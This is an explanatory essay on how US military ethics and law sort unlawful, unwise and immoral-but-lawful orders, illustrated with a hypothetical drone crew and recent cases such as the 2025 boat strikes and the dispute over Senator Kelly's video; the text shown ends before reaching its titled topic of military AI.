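# Unlawful, unwise and immoral-but-lawful orders: the distinction in military ethics and its use in military AI

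## What are the three kinds of order, and how is a soldier taught to respond?

Writers and instructors in military ethics, especially in the United States, commonly sort questionable orders into three kinds. An *unlawful order* requires a crime, breaks other binding law, or exceeds the authority of the person giving it. An *unwise order* is lawful, but the recipient thinks it will fail, waste lives or resources, or defeat its own purpose. An *immoral but lawful order* breaks no law, but the recipient thinks it is seriously wrong. Soldiers are usually taught to refuse an unlawful order, to advise against an unwise one and then obey it, and to object to an immoral one or step down from their post rather than carry it out.

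A hypothetical crew, a pilot and a sensor operator, watches a village through the camera of an armed drone. Over one week their commander gives them three orders.

- *The market order.* Fire on a market where everyone present is a civilian, to punish the village for sheltering fighters. This is a war crime, and the crew should refuse.
- *The courier order.* Kill an armed enemy courier on an empty road. He is a lawful target, but the crew has followed him for days and expects him to lead them to a weapons store that night. The crew should tell the commander so, and fire if he insists.
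- *The house order.* Strike a house where an enemy commander is asleep near two children. The unit's lawyer has weighed the expected civilian deaths against the military gain and found the strike lawful. The crew thinks that killing the children for that gain is seriously wrong. They should say so, ask to be excused, and if necessary give up the post.

The answers to the market and courier orders are fairly settled, but American writers disagree about whether the crew given the house order must obey in the end, may resign, or may refuse outright.

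### Why armies need obedience, and where it stops

The classic argument for obedience comes from the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argues that the military profession exists to serve the state, and that political direction enters it only at the top. For that direction to reach the bottom, every level must be able to count on prompt obedience from the level below. Huntington therefore ranks loyalty and obedience as the highest military virtues, and judges officers by how quickly and well they carry out a policy, whatever its merits.

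There is also a democratic argument for obedience. In Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* (2020), a former judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces points out that obedience to the President and the Secretary of Defense gives civilians control of the armed forces. A crew that struck only the targets it approved of would be making policy without having been elected to do so.

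The main reason for a legal limit is to hold people responsible for crimes committed under orders. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, said that without one, subordinates escape liability because they had orders, their superiors escape because the orders were acts of state, and almost nobody answers for the gravest crimes. Under the present American rule, a soldier may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and he risks punishment if he disobeys it. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

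The presumption of lawfulness also has a practical basis. War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* quotes the judges in the High Command Case, the Nuremberg trial of senior German officers, who held that a subordinate need not "screen the orders of superiors for questionable points of legality". Someone else therefore has to screen them. The former judge writing for Just Security describes a "compact" in which service members obey and the chain of command, in exchange, maintains a real process for checking that orders are lawful, with roughly 4,600 uniformed lawyers to help run it. The crew's trust in the lawyer's opinion on the house order depends on that compact.

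### The two American oaths

In the US Air Force, the pilot of an armed drone is normally a commissioned officer and the sensor operator is normally enlisted, so the two have sworn different oaths. Officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, to bear true faith and allegiance to it, and to discharge the duties of their office faithfully, but they do not promise to obey anyone. Enlisted personnel also swear to defend the Constitution, and they promise to obey the President and the officers appointed over them, in accordance with regulations and military law.

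*Duty at All Costs* (Clifford, 2007) emphasizes this difference. Clifford, a retired Navy chaplain who taught ethics at the Naval Academy, treats defending the Constitution as the goal of an officer's entire service. He concludes that officers have a particular duty to speak up for the enlisted people who suffer most of the casualties. He seems right about who should object first, but officers and enlisted people must both refuse the market order, and neither could use the commander's instructions as a defence in court. The officer's oath doesn't make refusal safe either. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war was unlawful and believed he was defending the Constitution by refusing. The Army denied his resignation and put him on trial.

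### Huntington's list of conflicts

People often trace the scheme to Huntington, whose own list is longer and whose answers are less clear-cut. He presents his account as an ideal type deduced from the function of an army, and doesn't expect any real officer corps to conform to it completely.

Huntington begins with conflicts inside the military between obedience and professional competence. He thinks a subordinate who expects a superior's order to end in disaster should state his objection if he can, and then obey. Disobedience is justifiable only if the subordinate fully understands the superior's goal and, because of circumstances the superior doesn't know about, can achieve it only by disobeying. Huntington thinks this happens rarely, because disrupting the chain of command usually does more harm than the disobedience does good. His classic example is Admiral Nelson, who regarded destroying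 the French as the great order from which all the little ones sprang. Under this test, the drone crew might be justified in sparing the courier if it had just learned his destination and could not reach the commander. The exception no longer applies once the commander has heard the argument and insists.

The same conflict can arise more slowly over doctrine, when a junior officer has better tactics than those in the manual and his seniors reject them. Huntington says the officer should weigh the gain in military efficiency against the damage to the chain of command, and press on if the gain is larger.

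He then turns to conflicts between obedience and values outside the profession, where the superior is a civilian politician. He distinguishes four.

When a politician's policy looks like folly, the officer states his view and then makes the best of a bad situation. Huntington argues that standards of military efficiency are concrete enough for an officer to prove a point by them, but that no agreed political standard exists by which he could prove his judgement better than the politician's. *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders* (Atkinson, 2015) quotes him as saying that the statesman's superior political wisdom "must be accepted as a fact". Huntington applies this even to the German generals of the late 1930s who expected Hitler's foreign policy to ruin the country. In his view, those who joined the resistance had forgotten that questions of war and peace were not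 theirs to decide, as had General MacArthur when he opposed the conduct of the Korean War.

Huntington permits a soldier to disobey a politician whose order is absurd by professional standards and concerns a purely military matter. The usual presumption that the superior knows more no longer holds, and a politician has no business deciding whether battalions should advance or retreat, as Hitler did late in the war.

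If a politician admits that an order is illegal, the officer is justified in disobeying it. If the politician claims that it is legal and the officer doubts it, a court should settle the matter. If no court can, the officer studies the law and decides for himself, giving considerable weight to the politician's opinion.

Huntington's example of an order that violates basic morality is an order to commit genocide. He holds that soldier and politician are equals as moral judges and that the soldier can't give up his own conscience. But he also says that politicians often break ordinary morality for the good of the state, and that the officer should obey as a soldier but disobey as a man. He expects the officer to obey in all but the most extreme cases, and thinks conscience only rarely justifies disobedience.

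The permission to disobey an absurd military order applies only if the order has no political implications. Huntington concedes that strategy and policy overlap widely, and says that political considerations prevail where they do. Colonel Andrew Milburn argues in *Breaking Ranks* that modern operations no longer allow a clear line between military effects and policy, which would mean that the permission hardly ever applies.

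The three-part scheme simplifies Huntington and in places departs from him. He says an officer is *justified* in disobeying an illegal order, while current teaching makes refusal a duty. He gives two opposite answers for unwise orders from civilians, depending on whose expertise is at stake, and current teaching gives one. Leaving the post is half of the taught response to the house order, but his answer about morality doesn't include it. A later critic, Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, thinks the gap is even larger because Huntington's model contains no professional duty to disobey civilians who abuse their public trust.

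### How instructors teach it now

*Frameworks for Dissent and Principled Resignation in the US Military* (2020) gives the clearest short statement of the scheme. Steven Katz wrote it as a primer for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs while he was a student at the US Army War College. An officer presumes an order to be legal and carries it out. If she doubts its legality, she consults her legal staff and asks the issuing authority to clarify. She must refuse an order that proves illegal, such as one to target civilians intentionally. On what Katz calls the traditionalist view, she responds to unwise and immoral orders in the same way if they are lawful, by arguing against them within the chain of command and then executing them. Critics of this view propose a separate response to immoral orders, with some favouring quiet resignation and others open disobedience.

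Instructors on the US Naval Academy's course in ethics and moral reasoning treat the duty to disobey unlawful orders as obvious. Their course page, *Is Obedience a Virtue*, oddly explains the duty by saying that loyalty to *moral norms* ranks above loyalty to a commanding officer. This conflates unlawful orders with immoral but lawful ones, which the scheme is supposed to separate. A midshipman who took the explanation literally would refuse the house order as well as the market order.

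The same shift appears in older American teaching. The philosopher Manuel Davenport, in an essay reprinted in NDU Press' *Military Ethics* (1987), ranks an officer's duty to humanity first, to the nation as client second, and to the profession third. He derives humanity's top place from the laws of war and the Nuremberg trials, so his argument strictly supports little more than refusing crimes, though the ranking sounds like permission to put conscience above orders. Official teaching also emphasizes the law. *The Armed Forces Officer* (NDU Press, 2017), a textbook for US officers, states that the public expects its forces to be effective and accountable before the law.

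All of this is American. The Brazilian edition makes Huntington's list available to officers who read Portuguese, but that doesn't show they are taught it. The American reasoning also may not fully apply elsewhere. As the former judge notes in Just Security, members of some other armed forces swear their oath to a head of state or to a service, so they can't argue from a constitution in quite the same way.

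### Three questions, eight combinations

An unlawful order breaks the law, an unwise order will not work, and an immoral order is morally wrong. These are separate faults, and an order can have one or several of them.

Atkinson disputes how separate the three questions are. In his 2015 monograph, he argues that American constitutional law requires state action to serve a legitimate end by means with some rational connection to it, so the legal question already contains a weak version of the questions about wisdom and morality. This is only a minimum, so a lawful order can still be unwise or immoral. Atkinson grants that a policy can be a very poor way of reaching its goal and still be good law, and the courier order is an example.

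With a yes or a no to each, there are eight combinations.

| Is it legal? | Will it work? | Is it right? | Taught response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Obey |
| Yes | No | Yes | Advise, then obey (the courier order) |
| Yes | Yes | No | Object or leave (the house order) |
| Yes | No | No | **None: two responses conflict** |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse |
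| No | No | No | Refuse |

On paper, illegality settles how a soldier should respond to the orders in the lower half of the table. In practice, officers treat small breaches more loosely. Clifford recalls that when he was a junior officer, a senior told him to spend money on an item that official instructions implicitly prohibited. Clifford voiced his unease and was satisfied when the senior took responsibility by putting the instruction in writing.

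The fourth row has a gap because two of the responses conflict. If the commander asleep in the house is also the man the crew hopes to follow to the weapons store, the strike is still lawful, but the crew now thinks it both unwise and immoral. The crew would fire under "advise, then obey" but leave its seats under "object or leave." Anyone who teaches three distinct responses therefore needs a rule for which one prevails. Traditionalists avoid the problem because they give the same answer to unwise orders and to immoral but lawful ones.

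One option is to base the response on the graver failing, which requires measuring how grave each failing is. Clifford offers a four-step scale: tasks that an officer can perform with minimal moral discomfort, such as wearing a disliked uniform; tasks that cause substantial discomfort; tasks that significantly compromise the officer's moral standards; and tasks that he must not perform, such as war crimes. He admits that nobody can definitively draw the line between the two middle steps, which is the line the crew would need.

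The table also depends on the crew knowing the answers. If they are unsure whether an order is legal, the presumption of lawfulness means they treat it as lawful unless it is obviously criminal. The scheme has no such default for morality, and instructors at the U.S. Naval Academy leave students to work out whether obeying an order while in moral doubt is blind obedience.

Actual policies have fit several rows at once. In 2003 the Judge Advocates General, the senior lawyers of the US armed services, objected to the "enhanced interrogation" of detainees on legal, moral and operational grounds, while Justice Department memoranda, later withdrawn, found it lawful. If the military lawyers were right on all three grounds, the policy belonged in the bottom row and an interrogator had to refuse. If they were wrong only about the law, it belonged in the fourth row, and he had no settled instruction.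 Katz reports that Milburn classed it as lawful but immoral and said he would have refused anyway.

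## When is an order unlawful?

American military law has a set of tests for unlawful orders but no definition. An interrogator in 2003 who needed to know whether the military lawyers or the Justice Department had the law right therefore had no definition to look up. The tests are spread over two passages of the Manual for Courts-Martial, the presidential order that governs American military trials. One passage explains Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice (the federal statute on military crimes), which makes it an offence to disobey a superior officer's lawful command. The other explains Article 92, which covers general orders and regulations. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints both passages for lawyers who advise troops.

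### Authority, duty, rights and law

Whoever gives the order must have the authority to give it. That authority can come from a law, a regulation, a custom of the service or another order, and it doesn't always match rank. A sentry can give a binding order to a soldier he does not outrank, while a very senior official may have no power of command. The former judge writing for Just Security notes that the staff of the National Security Council often pass "guidance" to the Pentagon. This guidance is an order if it comes from the President and directs a military duty, but only a suggestion if it comes from the staff, even from the National Security Advisor. Officials therefore write "cabinet memos" to record which directions are the President's own. A White House aide who telephoned the drone crew and told them to kill the courier would not have given them an order.

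The order must also relate to military duty, which under the Manual includes anything reasonably necessary to accomplish a mission or to protect the morale, discipline and usefulness of a unit. This definition is broad, and UCMJ Defense's *What to Know About Obeying an Unlawful Military Order*, a law firm's guide, lists orders that courts have upheld and rejected. One court upheld an order that a 25-year-old service member end his relationship with a 14-year-old girl. Another, in 1955, accepted the use of enlisted men in an officers' mess, because an order that benefits the command may also benefit individuals. But in 1958 a court found that an order requiring a man on leave to report finances unrelated to the military had no military purpose. An order also fails if its only aim is a private benefit, or if the superior gives it only to increase the punishment for an offence he expects the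 subordinate to commit. Judges still apply the requirement, as in the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals' *United States v. Hayes* (2025).

Under the same passage, a soldier's conscience, religion or personal philosophy can't justify disobeying an otherwise lawful order, so the drone crew's horror at the house order doesn't affect whether it is lawful.

A lawful order also must not conflict with the statutory or constitutional rights of the person who receives it. For example, a commander can't order a suspect to confess.

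Finally, a general order is unlawful if it is contrary to the Constitution, federal law or a lawful order from higher up. This is easy to apply when a statute is specific. For example, an officer who stations armed men at a polling place commits a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, unless they are needed to repel armed enemies. The Posse Comitatus Act is much harder to apply. It forbids using the Army or Air Force to enforce the law at home, except where the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, and the Insurrection Act allows it when the President considers that rebellion or obstruction has made ordinary enforcement impracticable. A soldier who doubted his orders when sent into an American city would therefore have to second-guess the President's judgement of the facts.

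Most of these tests concern the relationship between superior and subordinate, and hardly any concern the person being attacked. The commander has authority over the drone crew, striking targets is the crew's job, and firing on the market wouldn't violate the crew's rights. The market order is unlawful only because the law prohibits killing civilians.

### Disobeying at one's peril

Orders are presumed lawful unless they are patently illegal, so the crew doesn't have to run through the tests every time. Anyone who disobeys does so, in the Manual's phrase, "at the subordinate's peril". The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer is five years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge, or death in time of war. The maximum confinement is two years for disobeying a general order and six months for most other orders. A soldier's honest belief that an order was unlawful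 does not protect him if the order was in fact lawful.

The soldier also learns whether the order was lawful only after he has disobeyed it, when a military judge decides the question at his court-martial. In *United States v. New* (2001), a soldier who had refused to deploy to Macedonia in a United Nations uniform argued that the members of the court-martial, the military equivalent of a jury, should have decided whether the order was lawful. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces rejected the argument.

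Courts will not rule on the legality of some orders, even when it is seriously disputed. *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?* (Ford, 2017) describes how Captain Nathan Smith deployed to Kuwait in 2016 for the campaign against Islamic State while suing in federal court, claiming that the order was illegal. The judge dismissed the suit because the decision to wage war belonged to the political branches. Ehren Watada refused to deploy, and at his court-martial the judge applied the same doctrine and would not let him argue that the Iraq war was unlawful. For such orders, the presumption of lawfulness in practice settles the question, though it was meant only as a starting point.

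Official legal opinions make it even harder to refuse. Ghiotto (2025), a law professor, argues that a legal justification from the administration gives an order a "gloss of lawfulness", which officers struggle to see past because the standard is vague and overly legalistic. He thinks that neither officers nor their lawyers are well placed to judge such complex questions. Because they face severe consequences for a mistake, they have a strong incentive to obey. Project On Government Oversight's *Fact Sheet* adds that the chain of command that issued the order also leads the prosecution of anyone who refuses it. The group, a Washington watchdog, wants Congress to move these trials outside the chain of command, as it has done for sexual assault cases.

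### When obedience is a defence

An order can be unlawful even if a court cannot punish the person who obeyed it. Under Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d), acting under orders is a defence to any offence unless the accused knew that the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. The defence therefore fails for a military lawyer who recognises a subtle illegality that most soldiers would miss, and for a soldier who misses an illegality that most people would recognise.

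As the former judge explains in Just Security, the military judge rules on whether the order was lawful, while the members of the court-martial usually decide what a reasonable person would have known. According to the official discussion of the rule, someone who carries out a lawful order is *justified*, meaning that he did nothing wrong, while someone who carries out an unlawful order is at most *excused*, meaning that the act was wrong but he is not legally to blame for it.

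| The order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Justified | Guilty of disobedience |
| Unlawful, but he doesn't know it and an ordinary person wouldn't | Excused | Not guilty, if the judge agrees that it was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful, or he knows that it is unlawful | No defence for a crime he commits | Not guilty |

Second Lieutenant William Calley was tried for the killings at My Lai in 1968, where his platoon shot hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. He testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had told him to "waste" the people his men had rounded up, which Medina denied. The court found that such an order would have been "palpably illegal" to Calley whether he was the most ignorant person in the Army in Vietnam or the most intelligent. Later defendants have mostly not argued that they were following orders. In 2008, American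 soldiers in Iraq shot four prisoners beside a canal on their first sergeant's order. One pleaded guilty and another blamed combat stress. Ford notes that nobody used the order as a defense, and that some men in the unit had refused it.

The Abu Ghraib prosecutions were less straightforward. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded American forces in Iraq, had authorized interrogators to use dogs, sleep deprivation and extreme temperatures, none of which the Army's field manual permitted at the time. Ford considers the authorization an illegal order. An infantryman might not have recognized it as one, but the soldiers at Abu Ghraib handled detainees, and the Army expected them to know the manual. Several pleaded superior orders, and the defense failed each time. Most of the abuse also went far beyond anything Sanchez had approved. Ford points out that a soldier could deny knowingly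 breaking the rules only by admitting he had never learned them, which is also dereliction of duty. Whether an order is obviously unlawful therefore seems to depend partly on the soldier's job, although the rule refers only to an ordinary person.

### The Rome Statute and the black flag

Other legal systems use the idea of a manifestly unlawful order. The Royal Australian Air Force teaches its members that they can be held to account for obeying one, and warns that some of them do not know this.

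Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, starts from the opposite presumption to the American rule. Superior orders do not relieve a person of responsibility unless all three of these conditions hold: he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The article does not extend this rule to war crimes, so a soldier accused of one can still argue that the order was not manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the treaty, but an American court-martial and the International Criminal Court would probably treat most such soldiers alike. Both are more lenient than the Nuremberg tribunal, whose charter allowed superior orders only as a reason for a lighter sentence.

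The Israeli test for a manifestly unlawful order comes from the trial of border police who shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in October 1956. Most of the victims were coming home from work and did not know that a curfew had begun. The military court convicted eight of the policemen and held that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying over it like a black flag. The illegality must be obvious to people who are not lawyers, and it must be morally revolting.

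The Israeli rule also treats refusal differently. As Israeli military law is usually read, a soldier who refuses an order escapes punishment only if the order was *manifestly* unlawful. If it was merely unlawful, he should obey and complain afterwards. An American soldier can in principle be acquitted by showing that the order was unlawful, even if it was not manifestly so.

The black flag can mislead soldiers because it relies on revulsion. A crew looking at two sleeping children might well judge the house order unlawful, although it is lawful. The American legal scholar Mark Osiel gives a fuller account, in which an order's moral gravity, its procedural irregularity and the clarity of the law against it together make its illegality obvious. The house order is grave, but the unit's lawyer has reviewed it in the normal way and no clear rule forbids it.

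### Orders that are unlawful but not obviously so

The middle row of the table is the difficult one. The July 2023 text of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which the Orders Project was still printing in December 2025, requires soldiers to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit law of war violations", including orders that the particular subordinate knows to be illegal. The manual limits this duty where the subordinate is not competent to judge whether someone has broken the rule. Following the High Command judges, it also lets him presume that an order is lawful unless he has specific knowledge to the contrary.

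So the manual neither requires a person to refuse an order in the middle row nor protects them if they do. Ford similarly concludes that subordinates must carry out a strike that risks civilian lives if their commander's judgement about proportionality is reasonable, even if they would have judged differently.

Suppose the drone crew receives an order that is not obviously unlawful, but they think there is a 70% chance that it is. If they refuse, they face roughly a 30% chance that a judge will find the order lawful and a court-martial will convict them. If they obey, they will almost certainly have a defence, because they only suspected that the order was unlawful and did not know it. A crew that cared only about staying out of prison would therefore obey every order of this kind, however strong its doubts.

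There are ways to avoid that choice. Under Army doctrine, a soldier who doubts an order should ask the person who issued it what it means, consult a lawyer if there is time, and otherwise use his best judgement. Under the Law of War Manual, nobody should read an order as implicitly authorizing a violation of the law of war. If the commander tells the crew to "clear the road", and a bus is coming up behind the courier, they should take the order to apply only to the courier. Read that way, the order is lawful and they can obey it.

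### Should Congress define the term?

*Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* (Maurer, 2026) argues that Congress should define the term because no statute, service regulation or passage of the Manual for Courts-Martial does. Maurer, a retired Army lawyer who has taught at West Point, also objects that obeying an unlawful order carries no criminal penalty in itself. Military law punishes a soldier who disobeys a lawful order, but a soldier who obeys an unlawful one faces charges only for whatever crime he commits in doing so, and the duty to refuse rests on professional expectation.

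Maurer's reading conflicts with the common claim that the Uniform Code codifies the duty to refuse. Project On Government Oversight, for instance, makes this claim, but the provisions it cites only limit the defence of superior orders and define the offence as disobeying a *lawful* command. Maurer's reading fits the text better. However, dereliction of duty is already a crime, and under the Manual a duty can arise from the custom of the service, so a prosecutor might try to charge a soldier with neglecting a customary duty to refuse. Maurer would remove the doubt by writing the duty into the dereliction article.

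His main proposal is a new Article 90a, under which an order would be unlawful if it meets any of five conditions:

1. It directs a crime, or a violation of any other federal law, treaty or state law.
2. It conflicts with the statutory or constitutional rights of the person receiving it.
3. It exceeds the authority of the person giving it.
4. It is contrary to the Constitution, including the division of powers between the branches of government and the rights of individuals.
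5. It is not clear, specific and narrowly drawn to accomplish a valid military purpose.

A companion Article 90b would make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give an unlawful order or pass one on. It would cover officers who relay unlawful orders from the President or the Secretary of Defense. Maurer would keep the presumption of lawfulness, but a subordinate could no longer base it solely on the superior's rank, how routine the task is, or trust in the superior's judgement. He suspects from experience that these mostly determine whether anyone questions an order.

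Eugene Fidell, a former Coast Guard lawyer and one of the Sourcebook's editors, took the opposite view in 2020. In a passage Maurer quotes, he wrote that military law "is probably as clear as it can be", given how unpredictable operations are and how many people can give orders. He added that every military lawyer has training on the subject, and that a soldier with serious doubts should ask one unless he has to act immediately.

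Fidell seems right about definitions. Four of Maurer's conditions collect rules that are already in the Manual, as Maurer largely acknowledges, and they don't resolve the harder question of how those rules apply to a particular order. Knowing that an order is unlawful if it violates a treaty doesn't help much when lawyers disagree about whether it does. The fifth condition may go too far. Many legitimate combat orders are vague or broad, and the draft could make an order unlawful just because it is badly worded.

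Specific prohibitions have worked better. Congress eventually solved the interrogator's problem with the McCain amendment, which bars Defense Department personnel from using any interrogation technique that the Army's field manual doesn't authorize. Ford thinks that no defensible legal argument for waterboarding remains, and that any service member would have to refuse an order to do it. Congress moved the order from the middle row of the table to the bottom row without defining "unlawful order".

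Maurer's argument about lawyers is stronger than Fidell's. Fidell's advice depends on soldiers being able to get independent legal advice, and in February 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, fired the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that they would be "roadblocks". The new offences Maurer proposes would give officers their own reason to check an order before passing it down, though, as he concedes, President Trump would not sign them into law. According to CNN reporting relayed in AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond*, the top lawyer to the Joint Chiefs of Staff has advised commanders who receive an unlawful order to ask to retire.

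### The boat strikes

In September 2025, American forces began killing people on boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. By Maurer's count, they carried out at least 35 strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that year, over the objections of senior military lawyers. The head of US Southern Command, who had expressed reservations, retired early. The lawfulness of two different orders is in question.

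On 28 November 2025, CNN and the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had ordered the chain of command to "kill them all" during the first strike. Two people survived the first missile, and a later missile killed them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who directed the mission, briefed members of Congress that December. Members from both parties said afterward that he denied having received such an order. Maurer, writing in January 2026, treats what Hegseth said and how Bradley understood it as unresolved.

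If Hegseth did order the survivors' deaths, Maurer thinks that Bradley should have disobeyed, because the men were shipwrecked and posed no threat. This judgement is more secure than most about orders, because the Law of War Manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The manual also prohibits orders to give no quarter, meaning to leave no survivors. Under its rule of interpretation, an officer who heard "kill them all" before the first missile could read it as an order to attack everyone aboard the boat, but could not properly read it as permission to kill them once they were helpless in the water.

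The general order to strike the boats is harder to judge. Most of the experts who have commented, including former military lawyers, consider the strikes illegal, but a drone operator who applied the tests in the Manual for Courts-Martial might not see why. As Maurer shows, the order reaches her through the chain of command, relates to a military mission and infringes none of her own rights. To apply the remaining test, she would have to decide whether the strikes exceed the President's constitutional powers, breach the federal murder statutes or violate a treaty, and whether carrying drugs can make a boat's crew a military threat. Maurer doesn't think the answers are necessarily obvious to someone without legal training.

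The operator is therefore in the middle row. If she fires, she probably has a defence. If she refuses, the court will presume that the order was lawful, and a judge might decline to rule on the President's power to order the campaign, as judges did in the cases of Watada and Smith. Someone who knew more could have a different legal duty under the same order. A military lawyer who studied it and concluded that it was murder would be in the bottom row, because he would know it was unlawful.

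Maurer's draft Article 90a wouldn't have solved the operator's problem. Three of its conditions cover the objections to the strikes, but she would still have needed someone to tell her whether those objections were correct.

### The lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all military or intelligence veterans, posted a 90-second video urging service members to refuse illegal orders. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, told them, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." He was right that they can refuse, and if an order is clearly illegal, they must. But the law is clear only in extreme cases, and the video gave no examples of illegal orders.

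Trump called it seditious behaviour punishable by death. Federal prosecutors sought charges against several of the lawmakers, and on 10 February 2026 a grand jury in Washington refused to approve them. Hegseth pursued Kelly separately because Kelly was the only one of the six who had formally retired from the military and so remained under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. In January Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could have cut his retired rank and pay.

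In the censure letter quoted in *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026), Hegseth accused Kelly of intending to make troops refuse *lawful* orders. He distinguished "abstract legal education" about patently illegal orders from advice to refuse particular operations that Kelly had called illegal. The accusation depends on those operations being lawful. If the boat strikes were unlawful, Kelly was advising troops to do what the law allows.

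On 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment. He found that Kelly was likely to win his claim that Hegseth had retaliated against him for speech protected by the First Amendment. The government appealed, relying mainly on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an active-duty Army doctor who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey orders to deploy to Vietnam. According to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026), the main issue on appeal is whether that reasoning extends to retired officers. No court has used Kelly's case to rule on the boat strikes or on what makes an order unlawful.

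Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said* reports that, at the hearing on 7 May 2026, the government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone in the video to disobey lawful orders. According to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members argued*, he also accepted that an instructor at West Point or the Naval Academy could properly tell students what Kelly had told the troops. He argued that Kelly's case was different because of its context, including Kelly's interviews about the boat strikes and the National Guard deployments. On that argument, a retired officer may teach the rule but risks punishment if he says which current orders break it. The rule is of little use to a soldier facing an order in the middle row unless the soldier also knows how it applies to that order.

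Two of the three appeal judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). Leon's order was still in force in mid-September, according to the tabloid RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026). KJZZ's *Sen. Kelly marks 1 year since he told service members they can* (2026) reports that when the lawmakers marked the video's anniversary in November, Kelly said Trump was now threatening more members of Congress with prosecution.

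## When is an order merely unwise?

Service members are taught to respond to a merely unwise order, such as the courier order, by giving their advice and then obeying. This may look perverse, since the drone crew could well be right that killing the man now would lose them the weapons store. Several arguments support obeying anyway, though they don't all cover the same orders.

### Why obey an order that looks foolish?

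The commander may know something the crew doesn't. Perhaps an informant has told him that the courier is carrying the go-ahead for an attack that afternoon, or another unit has already found the store. *What Discord Follows* (Cohn, Margulies and Robinson, 2019) points out that armies have hierarchies partly because a broad overview sometimes matters more than the view from the ground. But according to *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, subordinates often understand a battle better than their superiors do, so rank alone doesn't show who is right. This is why the advice comes first. Once the crew has reported, the commander knows what they know as well as what he already knew, and they have much less reason to trust their judgement over his.

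Other units may also be relying on the order. Suppose a patrol is about to cross the road, and the commander has told its leader that the courier will be dead by four o'clock. If the crew spares him, the patrol will meet an armed man it believes is dead. How much this matters depends on the operation. The U.S. Army expects commanders to keep tight control of air assaults and river crossings, in which many units must act together in a short time, and looser control of a pursuit. Even within an air assault, the fighting after the landing needs less precise timing than the flight and the landing.

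Both arguments lose their force if the superior is plainly mistaken and nobody else is relying on him. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist who worked on George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, argues that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong", which applies even in that case. In a 2021 article that the National Defense University reprints in a course reader for senior officers, he and the historian Richard Kohn argue that civilians have authority over the military because the Constitution gives it to them and voters can remove them, not because they are wiser. Huntington had asked officers to accept the statesman's greater political wisdom as a fact. On Feaver and Kohn's account, an officer who is certain that the President is making a mistake still owes him obedience.

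*To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022), an open letter from eight former defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also endorses civilians' right to insist on a policy that turns out to be a mistake, even if others warned against it. In return, the signatories want civilians to take responsibility for the results and to give officers ample opportunity to express doubts.

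In *President's Wrong Is His Right*, Feaver (2011) applied the idea to a decision he disliked. President Obama had just announced that he would withdraw troops from Afghanistan on a timetable that interrupted the following summer's fighting season. Feaver thought this extraordinarily risky and could find no explanation for the timing except the coming election. But he concluded that Obama was within his rights. The generals had offered a range of options, including some they didn't want to carry out, and had told him how risky they thought each one was. Obama accepted the risk, and they obeyed. Feaver wrote that if Obama proved wrong, it was up to the voters to act.

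That remedy depends on the voters finding out. In 2011 they could, because the generals' assessment had reached the public through Congress. Voters can't punish a bad decision about a secret operation, and they have no say over the officer who commands a drone crew. His authority ultimately comes from elected officials, but a foolish order about one courier may be entirely his own. For orders like that, the main reasons to obey are what he may know and who is relying on him.

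### What the advice should contain

Feaver and Kohn argue in the National Defense University reader that most of an officer's work comes before the decision. The officer should tell civilians what they need to hear, including practical problems they may have missed. For instance, if an official suggests keeping an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast indefinitely, the President should hear how that would affect later naval operations before he chooses. The officer should also develop options he thinks are bad, if only to show the President why, because hiding them would be a way of making the President's decision for him.

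Feaver and Kohn call this "speaking up" and contrast it with "speaking out", which means taking the disagreement to the press or to influential outsiders. They also dislike the phrase "best military advice", because to a civilian it can sound like a threat that choosing another option will bring criticism when the advice leaks. It also suggests that the military has a single view, but in 2006 some distinguished officers advised President Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it. If officers could refuse whatever they considered unwise, Bush would have faced refusals whatever he decided.

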